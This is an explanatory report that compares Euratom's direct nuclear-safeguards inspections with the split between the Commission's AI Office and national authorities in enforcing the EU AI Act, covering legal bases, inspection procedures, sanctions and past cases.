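# Central or national enforcement of technology rules in Europe: Euratom inspectors, the EU AI Act and regional verification of AI

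## What is the difference between central and national enforcement of EU rules?

The European Union makes laws for its 27 member states and relies mostly on their national authorities and courts to apply them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt them. Usually, a national authority then checks compliance, for example by inspecting a toy factory or a website, and a national court hears any disputes.

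The Commission ordinarily enforces EU law by supervising governments. If a member state fails to apply an EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which has the last word on what EU law means. *The proliferation of EU enforcement authorities* (Scholten, Luchtman and Schmidt, 2017) calls this indirect enforcement, because the Commission supervises other public authorities and does not deal with the company that broke the rule. In direct enforcement, an EU body monitors, investigates and penalises private firms itself. For a long time that happened only in competition law. Scholten and colleagues counted one EU body with such powers in 1999 and eight by 2017: three Commission departments, four agencies and the European Central Bank. Their count leaves out the Commission's nuclear inspectors, presumably because they work under a separate treaty.

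Here, "central enforcement" means direct enforcement by an EU body, and "national enforcement" means that member-state authorities investigate and penalise firms under common EU rules. Lawyers traditionally used "central enforcement" to mean the Commission's court cases against governments, as Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello point out in *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*.

Central enforcement remains the exception, even for technology rules. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) lists 171 EU digital laws, and the Commission has enforcement mandates under only 12 of them. It holds 18 mandates in total, ten exclusive and eight shared with member states.

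### Where an EU body gets its powers

The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, so an EU inspector's powers must come from a treaty article or a law based on one. A few articles are specific. One lets the EU give the European Central Bank tasks in banking supervision, and another provides for fines in competition cases. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for digital law, is much less specific. It lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national rules so that the EU's internal market works better, but leaves open who should enforce the harmonised rules.

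Under the Court of Justice's *Meroni* ruling of 1958, EU agencies may exercise only clearly defined executive powers, without discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. A 2014 judgment on the EU's securities markets agency relaxed this limit, and agencies may now have some discretion if the law defines it precisely. The limit does not apply to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but anyone designing a separate European AI inspectorate would have to take it into account.

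The Euratom treaty and the EU AI Act differ in who enforces them. Six states signed the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Euratom is still legally separate from the EU, though it acts through the Commission. The treaty itself empowers the Commission to send inspectors into member states and to penalise nuclear operators. Kilb, who writes from inside Euratom, finds in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (2015) that these powers are comparable only to those in EU competition law.

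The AI Act of 2024 is ordinary legislation, based mainly on Article 114. The European Parliament and the Council can change the AI Office's powers by passing another regulation, whereas removing the nuclear inspectors' powers would require every member state to ratify a treaty change. They amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Its preamble lists the late creation of national governance structures among the reasons why compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

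### What the AI Act regulates

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The most capable count as models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties, such as evaluating the models and assessing their risks.

An AI system is what people put to use. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that specified EU product law already regulates, or its intended use may fall within one of eight listed areas, which include education, justice and employment.

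A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work. Suppose an American company releases a general-purpose model, a Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and a Dutch hospital uses the tool to sort job applications. The American company is the provider of the model, the Spanish firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital is a deployer. The Commission's AI Office supervises the American company, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on their own country's market, would normally supervise the Spanish firm and the hospital. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

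### Supervision, enforcement and verification

Scholten and colleagues define enforcement broadly, as monitoring, investigating and sanctioning. It helps to consider these activities separately when comparing nuclear inspectors with AI regulators.

Supervision is continuous monitoring, whether or not anyone suspects that a rule has been broken. The European Central Bank monitors the large banks of the euro area in this way.

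Enforcement, in the narrower sense, starts with a suspected breach. An authority gathers evidence, decides whether the firm broke the law and, if so, orders it to stop or fines it. For example, the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

Verification tests a declaration against independent evidence. A nuclear operator declares how much material it holds and what the material is for, and Euratom's staff check that none of it has been diverted. Their finding may lead to a penalty but usually does not. Verification depends on a declaration, so where nobody has had to make one, an inspector can only supervise or investigate.

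### The range of arrangements

*Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law* (Söderlund and Larsson, 2024) describes two broad patterns, centralised and decentralised. Several mixed forms lie between them.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU inspectors alone | EU staff investigate and an EU body decides | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
| EU inspectors with national help | EU staff lead; national officials lend local powers | Surprise inspections in competition cases |
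| Joint teams | EU and national staff work on the same file | Supervision of large euro-area banks |
| National authorities with an EU board | National authorities decide; a board coordinates them | Data protection; most high-risk AI systems |
| National authorities alone | Each state investigates and punishes under its own procedures | Environmental crime |

In practice, central and national enforcement are less separate than the table suggests. None of the eight bodies that Scholten and colleagues studied had entirely replaced its national counterparts. The Commission's competition inspectors may search offices and, under extra conditions, private homes, but they cannot use physical force. In *Setting the Scene*, Luchtman (2023) describes this as a difference between compulsion and coercion: the Commission can fine a firm that will not cooperate, but it needs national officials to force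 entry.

One law can also contain several enforcement arrangements. The AI Act puts models under the AI Office and most high-risk systems under national authorities, which can propose joint investigations with the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Boards also differ in their powers. The European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. The European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, has only advisory and coordinating tasks, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

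Enforcement has become less centralised in some areas. The Commission used to enforce competition law itself, until a 2003 reform brought in national authorities as partners. Luchtman finds no overall plan behind these changes. Legislators mostly gave enforcement powers to bodies that already had another task in the same field, often after national enforcement had worked less well than hoped.

### The arguments for each

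One argument for EU inspectors is that the legislator can empower them to collect evidence anywhere in the participating states, whereas a national authority has to ask a foreign counterpart for help outside its own territory. Scholten and colleagues add that an EU body can combine this reach with pooled expertise and capacity. Another argument is that governments may doubt that their neighbours will be strict with their own large employers. Handing enforcement to a common body limits every government's ability to be lenient.

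These arguments are strongest where a few similar firms operate across the whole continent. The usual example is credit rating agencies, which the EU's securities agency supervises directly. Providers of general-purpose models look much like these agencies, unlike the employers, schools and hospitals that deploy high-risk systems.

The main objection to central enforcement is that the EU enforcer is the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals. Zenner and Koomen argue that this mix of roles exposes it to pressure. They report that in 2025, after American tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) cites media reports that the EU's trade commissioner lobbied to delay a penalty against Google,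 for fear of upsetting a trade truce with the United States. EU data protection law requires national regulators to be independent, but Zenner and Koomen find no equivalent duty on the Commission when it enforces. They write as advocates, since they are campaigning for a separate digital enforcement agency. Their argument also applies only to the Commission and does not weaken the case for another central enforcer.

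Mixed arrangements, whether EU inspectors with national help or joint teams, are meant to combine European reach with local powers and knowledge, but they depend on national law. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, needs national partners when a firm refuses to cooperate, and Luchtman notes that in some countries it is unclear which authority that partner is. Scholten and colleagues worry more about accountability. When a national authority has acted on EU instructions, it can tell its own parliament that the EU body was responsible, and that parliament may have no way to question the EU body or see its files.

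Governments give up less power to a board of national authorities than to a central enforcer. The board's members can share information about a firm active in several countries and agree on what counts as a breach, while each state still makes its own decisions. This works tolerably well when the states want similar things.

National enforcement suits rules that apply to many small and varied local actors, because a nearby authority knows them better. Voters also tend to accept it more readily. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello argue that it works when states implement EU law correctly and on time, fund its enforcement and are committed to it. They judge that the data protection system, which relies on national authorities and a board, did not meet these conditions, and that later digital laws, including the AI Act, copied its design anyway.

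Their own research tracked how all 27 member states put four digital laws into effect. It concluded that some decentralisation returns whatever arrangement the legislator picks, because states choose different authorities and set their own priorities. Laws with national or mixed enforcement did require more changes to national law, and Germany alone had to adjust more than thirty legal instruments. But the number of amended laws measures legislative work rather than consistency of enforcement, since two countries could amend very different numbers of laws and still treat the same firm identically.

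### Four tests

The later comparison of Euratom with the AI Act uses four tests: speed, expertise, uniformity and national resistance.

The best evidence on speed is the dates from real cases: when an authority learned of a problem, when it first demanded documents or entered a building, when it issued a binding order, and when the firm finally had to comply. The compliance date matters because it can come long after the decision. Google's appeals in the shopping case ran for more than seven years after the Commission's decision, and Zenner and Koomen say the conduct continued throughout. The time spent setting up an authority also counts. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their AI Act authorities and contact points. In March 2026, Marcelin found eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list, and the Commission marked three of those as awaiting final national adoption.

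Expertise is harder to observe, and headcount is a poor measure of it. Better evidence would be the number of staff who can do the technical work relative to the number of sites or models they must cover, and whether they can examine the material or the model directly. An inspectorate has the expertise it needs if it can reach a finding without relying on the firm's own account. Zenner and Koomen put the Commission's staffing shortfall for supervising the Digital Markets Act at 76%. They also warn that regulators without in-house skills come to rely on outside experts, some with undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny.

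Enforcement is uniform if the same conduct gets the same response in every member state. In 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian data protection authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines, while authorities in a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. These totals are at most weak evidence of uneven enforcement, because they are not adjusted for population or for where firms have their seat. Cases in which several authorities faced the same product are better evidence. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted quickly and issued an emergency order against ChatGPT, while the service stayed available in the rest of the EU.

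National resistance is anything a government does to stop an EU body from gaining powers or using those it has. It can be seen in Council votes, exemptions written into the final law, court challenges and refusals to admit inspectors. Missed deadlines are ambiguous evidence of resistance, because a ministry may lack money or staff. Zenner and Koomen describe Ireland protecting its position as host to most of the American platforms and Germany defending the powers of its federal and state authorities. They also describe smaller states conceding that they cannot enforce 171 digital laws alone. Motive needs separate evidence, because a government that objects to EU inspectors may be protecting a local employer or may have a fair point about the rights of the firms they search.

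## How do Euratom's inspectors check a nuclear plant?

Euratom's inspectors compare a nuclear operator's declarations with the plant's records, and then with the material in its stores and machines. This work, known as safeguards, is meant to detect diversion, which is the use of material for something other than its declared purpose. A missing drum of uranium is a safeguards problem even if it never hurts anyone. Nuclear safety is separate work that protects people from radiation, and it covers problems such as cracked pipes.

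### What the treaty requires

The legal basis for inspections is Chapter 7 of the Euratom Treaty, whose current text is in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the uses operators have declared. This covers ores, source materials (mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). The Commission must also make sure operators follow the treaty's supply rules and keep any promises Euratom has made to other countries. For example, a foreign supplier may sell uranium on condition that later exports need its approval.

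The Commission does not judge whether a declared use is sensible. Article 84 forbids it to discriminate between uses, although the system does not cover certain defence material.

Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Operators also need the Commission's approval for the chemical techniques they use to reprocess spent fuel, a process that separates out plutonium. Article 79 requires operators to keep records that account for all the material they use, produce or transport. Article 80 lets the Commission order an operator to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a supervised store. The Commission must return the material promptly if the operator asks.

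The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. It must consult a member state about each inspector only once, before the inspector's first assignment there. Inspectors who show their credentials may have access to all relevant places, data and people at any time, as far as safeguards require. The state can ask for its own officials to accompany them, but these officials must not delay the inspection. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission can obtain a compulsory order.

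An inspector who finds an infringement reports it to the Commission, which can act against the state, the operator or both. Article 82 lets the Commission issue a directive that sets the state a deadline for ending the infringement. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or another member state concerned can go to the Court of Justice without the formal warnings that normally come before a case against a government.

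Article 83 lists the sanctions against operators in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, whom the Commission and the state choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

The list contains no fines. The heaviest sanction, withdrawal of nuclear materials, is possible partly because Euratom legally owns special fissile materials, while operators have the right to use them. A fuel factory cannot run without uranium, so withdrawal could cost a company far more than most fines. An appeal to the Court suspends any of these sanctions unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

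### Before the inspectors arrive

Suppose a company wants to build a factory that presses enriched uranium powder into pellets and assembles them into reactor fuel. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out its detailed duties. The company must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. The complete declaration of technical characteristics is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

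The questionnaires for these declarations are long. They cover floor plans, the routes material will take, the type and accuracy of the instruments at each measurement point, and where inspectors could install seals and cameras. The inspectors have six months to send their first observations or ask for more information.

After consulting the operator and the member state, the Commission then adopts a decision for the plant that divides it into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves an area and, when necessary, all the material inside it. The decision also sets the main measurement points, how often stock is taken and how records are kept. The Commission agrees the arrangements for seals and cameras with the operator, so even a system with strong central powers involves some negotiation.

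Once the factory holds uranium, it reports every change in its stock to the Commission. The report lists amounts in grams and is due within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has changed.

Much of the checking happens before inspectors travel to a plant. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018), software checks whether each declaration is on time, complete and consistent, and pairs every shipment that one plant declares with the receipt that another declares, which is called transit matching. If the factory reports sending 500 kilograms to a customer who reports receiving 480, the Commission can see the mismatch from its offices in Luxembourg.

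### During the inspection

The factory must take stock of all its nuclear material every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between stocktakings. It sends the Commission provisional dates the year before and a detailed plan at least 40 days ahead. Stocktaking is a good time for an inspection because the operator must produce a complete list of what it holds.

The treaty gives operators no right to advance notice, but most visits are announced. In France, a planned inspection starts with a notification, according to *Inspections*, an entry in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur. The entry adds that France itself is formally the inspected party, even when the inspectors visit a company's site. The treaty, however, lets the Commission punish the company directly.

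On site, the inspectors audit the books. They trace a figure in a monthly report to the factory's accounts, then to an operating record such as a weighing slip, and then to the point where somebody took the measurement. They also check that the building still matches its declared characteristics, because a new door or pipe could give nuclear material a way out that no instrument monitors.

Next, inspectors count the finished fuel assemblies in the store and compare them with the operator's list, which is possible because each assembly is an identifiable item. If the list has 200 assemblies and the store has 199, measurement error cannot explain the difference. The same method works for most of the material at a power station, where fuel normally arrives and leaves as whole assemblies.

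Powder, pellets and scrap are harder to check, because a drum with the right label may have the wrong contents. Inspectors can weigh the drum and measure its radiation with a portable detector. Uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy, so inspectors can estimate how enriched the material is. For a more precise result, they take a sample for laboratory analysis.

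When there are too many drums to measure them all, inspectors can measure a random sample. Suppose an operator has emptied 30 drums in a store of 1,000. A random sample of 100 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one empty drum. If the operator had emptied only three, the chance would fall to 27%. Sampling is therefore much better at revealing a large theft spread over many drums than a small one.

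Inspectors can seal a container after measuring its contents. An intact seal at the next visit is evidence that nobody has opened the container and that the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras cover places where people have to keep moving material. Inspectors in Luxembourg review the footage and compare the movements they see with those the operator declared.

This review used to take a lot of time. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, describes a tool that inspectors have trained to pick out relevant activity. It cut the events needing close manual review from 700 to 11 over six months. That figure measures saved labour. The rate at which the tool misses real movements would be a better measure of its reliability, but the Joint Research Centre, which built the tool, reports only that it still catches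 everything that matters.

Within 30 days of the stocktaking, the operator sends the Commission a balance for each area and a list of every batch. The Commission compares these with the inspectors' measurements, the seals and the footage. If something does not match, it can send inspectors back or ask for an explanation, which the operator normally has to give within three weeks. The operator has to report a suspected loss as soon as it becomes aware of one.

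Finally, the Commission has to decide whether the evidence is enough to conclude that no diversion has taken place. A result can also be inconclusive, for example if a measurement is too uncertain to confirm the declaration.

### A material balance in numbers

To draw up the balance, the operator starts with the last measured stock, adds receipts and subtracts shipments. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The regulation defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory, the amount the operator finds.

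The table shows made-up figures for one year at the fuel factory. The last column gives the measurement error as a standard deviation, which describes how widely results scatter around the true value.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12,000 | 30 |
| Plus receipts | 50,000 | 60 |
| Minus shipments, including waste | 49,200 | 60 |
| Book inventory | 12,800 | |
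| Minus closing stock, as measured | 12,680 | 30 |
| Material unaccounted for | 120 | 95 |

Some measurements will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. If they are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(30² + 60² + 60² + 30²) = √9,000, or about 95 kilograms.

A gap of 120 kilograms is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, measurement error alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one balance out of five, so the gap is no sign of theft. A gap of 300 kilograms would be more than three standard deviations. Error alone would produce one that large only about once in 600 balances, so the inspectors would want an explanation.

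The regulation's articles set no numerical limit for an acceptable gap. A plant that handles loose material must test each balance against justified measurement and process uncertainties and keep the results. It must also record its estimates of random and systematic error separately, because random errors tend to cancel out over time while systematic errors can build up. For example, a scale that reads 0.1% too high on 50,000 kilograms of annual receipts adds 50 nonexistent kilograms to the records each year. If the same scale weighs the shipments, most of the error cancels out in the balance.

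If the estimate of measurement error is too large, a real loss of nuclear material would look normal. The Commission therefore evaluates the operator's measurement system as well as its results.

To hide a theft, a dishonest operator would have to falsify at least one entry so that the balance still came out at zero. If it claimed that missing material was still in the closing stock, inspectors might discover the lie by measuring the drum. If it invented a shipment or left out a receipt, its report would not match the other plant's. These independent checks make the balance much more useful than a company's ordinary accounts, which the same people could falsify from beginning to end.

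### How many inspections there are

In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who carried out 1,167 on-site inspections. Almost a tenth of these were unannounced, and about 60% were joint visits with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The inspectors monitored around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. Software and staff also checked about 9,000 accounting declarations a year.

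These figures amount to about nine inspections per inspector and fewer than two per installation. The averages are only a rough guide, because several inspectors may work on one visit and a reprocessing plant needs far more attention than a laboratory with a few grams of uranium. The figures also predate Britain's departure in 2020, when Euratom lost some of its largest sites.

The European Commission's *Make a difference*, a 2026 vacancy notice for an inspector, describes one of the two inspection units, which has 40 staff in four teams and covers several hundred places, including reactors, spent fuel stores and research centres. In 2017 all inspectors were permanent EU officials, but the advertised post can go to a temporary employee on an initial contract of one to four years.

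### What changed in 2025

Regulation 2025/974 replaced Regulation 302/2005, which had governed operators' declarations and records for two decades. The Commission proposed the new regulation in December 2023, the Council approved it in February 2025, and the Commission adopted it on 26 May. According to the European Commission (2025), it entered into force on 6 July 2025.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) explains the change. A 2022 evaluation found the old regulation successful overall but gradually less effective as the nuclear industry and information technology developed. The Commission consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities, and reported that they broadly shared its views. It held no public consultation and made no impact assessment, citing the sensitivity and technical detail of the subject. The Commission was therefore judging a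 system it runs itself, and outsiders had little chance to challenge its favourable conclusion.

The new preliminary declaration brings inspectors in earlier. For major installations, the first information must reach the Commission no later than the application for a construction licence. Engineers call this approach safeguards by design, and Finland and Belgium had already tried it. It is cheaper to plan space for a camera during design than to cut a hole in a concrete wall later.

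Operators must now also submit declarations electronically and, on a reasoned request, give inspectors an up-to-date digital list of inventory items. New questionnaires cover underground waste repositories and the plants that seal spent fuel into containers.

The regulation also reduces the burden on small users. It measures quantities in "effective kilograms", which count material partly by how useful it would be for a weapon. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 625 kilograms of uranium at 4% enrichment, which is typical of reactor fuel, but about 1.2 kilograms at 90%.

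Small holders in a member state can now report as a group if together they have no more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. A national authority supervises them, collects their figures and reports to the Commission. Euratom thus leaves some day-to-day supervision to national authorities where there are many users and the risk is low. In 2017, the places that inspectors verified every year held 99.99% of all material under safeguards, and the rest was scattered among small holders.

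The Commission proposed covering items other than nuclear material if they fell under Euratom's agreements with other countries, but the final regulation expressly excludes them.

The new rules also take effect in stages. The questionnaires for technical characteristics have applied since 16 December 2025, but operators will keep using the old formats for monthly reports and material balances until the new ones apply on 16 October 2028. The Council of the European Union notes that guidelines from 2005 remain in use until the Commission adopts updated ones, which should be available before most of the new formats apply. The rules will apply in full nearly five years after they were proposed. That delay does little harm in an industry whose plants run for decades, but it would be more serious for a technology that changes every few months.

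### Lingen and Sellafield

The Commission has rarely used its heavier sanctions. Its best-known case concerned Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. The company had sent low-enriched uranium to the United States by mistake, without accounting for it properly or notifying the Commission. In August 1990 the Commission decided to place the company under administration for four months, the longest period that Article 83 allows.

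This was the second most severe sanction on the list, and the Commission imposed it even though the uranium had gone astray by accident. Breaking the duties to keep records and make declarations is enough for a sanction under Article 83, even if no material was diverted. This makes sense because the system depends on accounts, and a company that does not know where its uranium is cannot show that nobody has stolen it.

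Advanced Nuclear Fuels challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed its case, C-308/90, in January 1993. The judgment confirmed that an EU institution could interfere directly in the running of a private company over its nuclear accounts. The case took almost two and a half years, and an appeal that long can delay a four-month measure until well after the original problem has gone, unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

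The Sellafield case shows the other route, which is action against a government. Sellafield is a large nuclear site in north-west England, then run by the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels. One of its oldest storage ponds, known as B30, contained spent fuel and debris from Britain's early reactors. High radiation and murky water kept the inspectors from checking the contents properly. They complained that they could not verify the material, and they did not need to show that any was missing.

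In March 2004 the Commission issued a directive to the United Kingdom under Article 82. It required a plan by 1 June to account properly for the pond's contents and give inspectors access to them, followed by progress reports every six months. Addressing the government was reasonable because the state owned the company and the work would cost a great deal of public money.

The directive could make Britain produce a plan, but Britain could not make Sellafield's old concrete pond safe to inspect within a few months. Workers first had to remove decades of fuel and sludge, and they were still doing so when Britain left Euratom in 2020. Legal powers made much less difference there than at Lingen, where the problem was the company's procedures, which an administrator could change quickly.

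### Has the system prevented diversion?

Kilb writes that the Commission's powers have ensured that no major case of diversion has been detected since the treaty took effect in 1958. This claim comes from inside the organisation, and it does not rule out minor or undetected diversions.

An incident in November 1968 makes Kilb's claim look doubtful. A ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, and the cargo never arrived. The most widely accepted account is that Israeli intelligence had arranged the purchase and took the uranium to Israel. Euratom eventually noticed the loss but could not recover the material, and the public learned of it only in 1977. The claim can be true only if "major" excludes natural uranium, which needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. Under today's formula, the whole cargo would come to at most 20 effective kilograms.

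For material that can be used more directly in weapons, the record is better evidence, but its strength depends on the size of the loss. In the example of the fuel factory, if inspectors investigated any gap above three standard deviations, or about 285 kilograms, the balance alone would reveal a theft of 500 kilograms about 99 times out of 100, but a theft of 100 kilograms only about one time in 40. Counting, seals and cameras improve these odds.

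A loss of 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium may be tolerable, since a thief would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it. Plutonium is more worrying. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of about 8 kilograms for the amount someone could make into a bomb. If a reprocessing plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 0.3%, one standard deviation is 15 kilograms. An annual balance would be unlikely to reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one weapon. Inspectors at such a plant therefore rely heavily on drawing up balances more often, so that less material passes through in each period, and on watching the process continuously.

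The absence of detected cases also means little where inspectors could not look. For years they could not properly verify the contents of the B30 pond, and a diversion from it might have gone unnoticed. Undeclared material is a further problem because it appears in no opening stock and leaves no gap in the balance. Inspectors would have to find it through an inconsistency elsewhere, such as a supplier's report of a shipment that the receiving plant's operator never reported.

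Kilb's claim that the Commission's powers explain the good record is even harder to test. Most European operators are electricity companies and fuel manufacturers that would gain little from diverting uranium and could lose their licences for it. National authorities grant those licences, so part of Europe's good record may be due to national law rather than the Commission's sanctions.

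## Who enforces which part of the AI Act?

Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most high-risk systems. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

One Euratom inspectorate covers all the material in a nuclear plant, but an AI product can have several enforcers because the model, the system and the organisation that uses the system may each come under a different authority.

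### General-purpose models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over Chapter V of the Act, which sets out the duties of model providers. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a provider but cannot open their own cases under Chapter V.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, has summarised the duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model has systemic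 risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

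The Commission will normally begin by requesting documents under Article 91, which covers the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, legal basis, deadline and the possible fines (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

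The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model, after consulting the European AI Board. It may evaluate any model if the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to show that the documents were inadequate. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, in some cases including its source code and weights.

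If there is a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties and the duty of most non-European providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

A provider that does not comply with a request from the Commission risks a fine. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

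The European Commission's *Article 93* has an odd gap. The first of its three kinds of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission apparently has to evaluate such a model before it can make the provider reduce a risk, yet the article sets no such condition for a recall. A recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend as "necessary and appropriate", the general test for all three measures, but a provider could still use the gap in court.

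Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have intentionally or negligently broken the rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation (European Commission, *Article 101*).

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is the fixed amount of €15 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. In theory, a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined more than its yearly turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

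Before fining the provider of an AI model, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must have prima facie evidence of an infringement, and the matter must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not expressly mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not give it.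 The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a case by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risky model, if a majority of the panel's members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A firm that builds products on a model can also prompt a case by complaining about the model's provider, and it may have good evidence because it receives part of the technical documentation.

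The Future of Life Institute thinks these outside routes could matter a great deal. The Commission says it will mainly monitor whether providers that have committed to an approved code of practice keep to it, and that these providers will benefit from increased trust. The institute also suggests that a member of the public could complain about a model to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. The Act does not clearly provide for this, and no court has ruled on it.

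### Systems under national authorities

The Act leaves AI systems to national market surveillance authorities unless it names another enforcer. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* shows that the type of authority depends on the field:

- For AI in a regulated product, it is normally the authority that already checks that product, such as a medical devices regulator.
- For high-risk AI that a bank or insurer uses directly in its financial services, it is normally the financial supervisor.
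- For most high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, it is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions.
- For AI that EU institutions use, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is an EU body.

Member states choose the authorities for the remaining high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education. They may also pick a different authority for products and finance if they ensure coordination. The Commission's initial list of national market surveillance authorities includes around 2,000 bodies, an average of more than 70 per member state, according to the law firm CMS in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The firm warns of fragmentation. The number alone is weak evidence of fragmentation, since many of these bodies probably cover a single sector or type of product and may see few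 AI cases.

Each authority is responsible for its own territory. If a Spanish company sells a recruitment tool in Spain and the Netherlands, the authorities of both countries can check it. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment normally leads a cross-border case.

### Systems under the AI Office

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The AI Omnibus made these powers expressly exclusive and widened them. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act* also covers cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same "undertaking", roughly a single business.

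There are exceptions, for which national authorities remain responsible:

- systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and cars;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help to run electricity and water supplies safely;
- systems that law enforcement authorities provide;
- systems that border management authorities provide;
- systems that financial institutions provide, where they fall under financial supervision;
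- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Act's preamble says that responsibility should stay at national level where a specialised regulator already covers the sector. For example, the AI Office would have to learn how an electricity grid fails, which an electricity regulator already knows.

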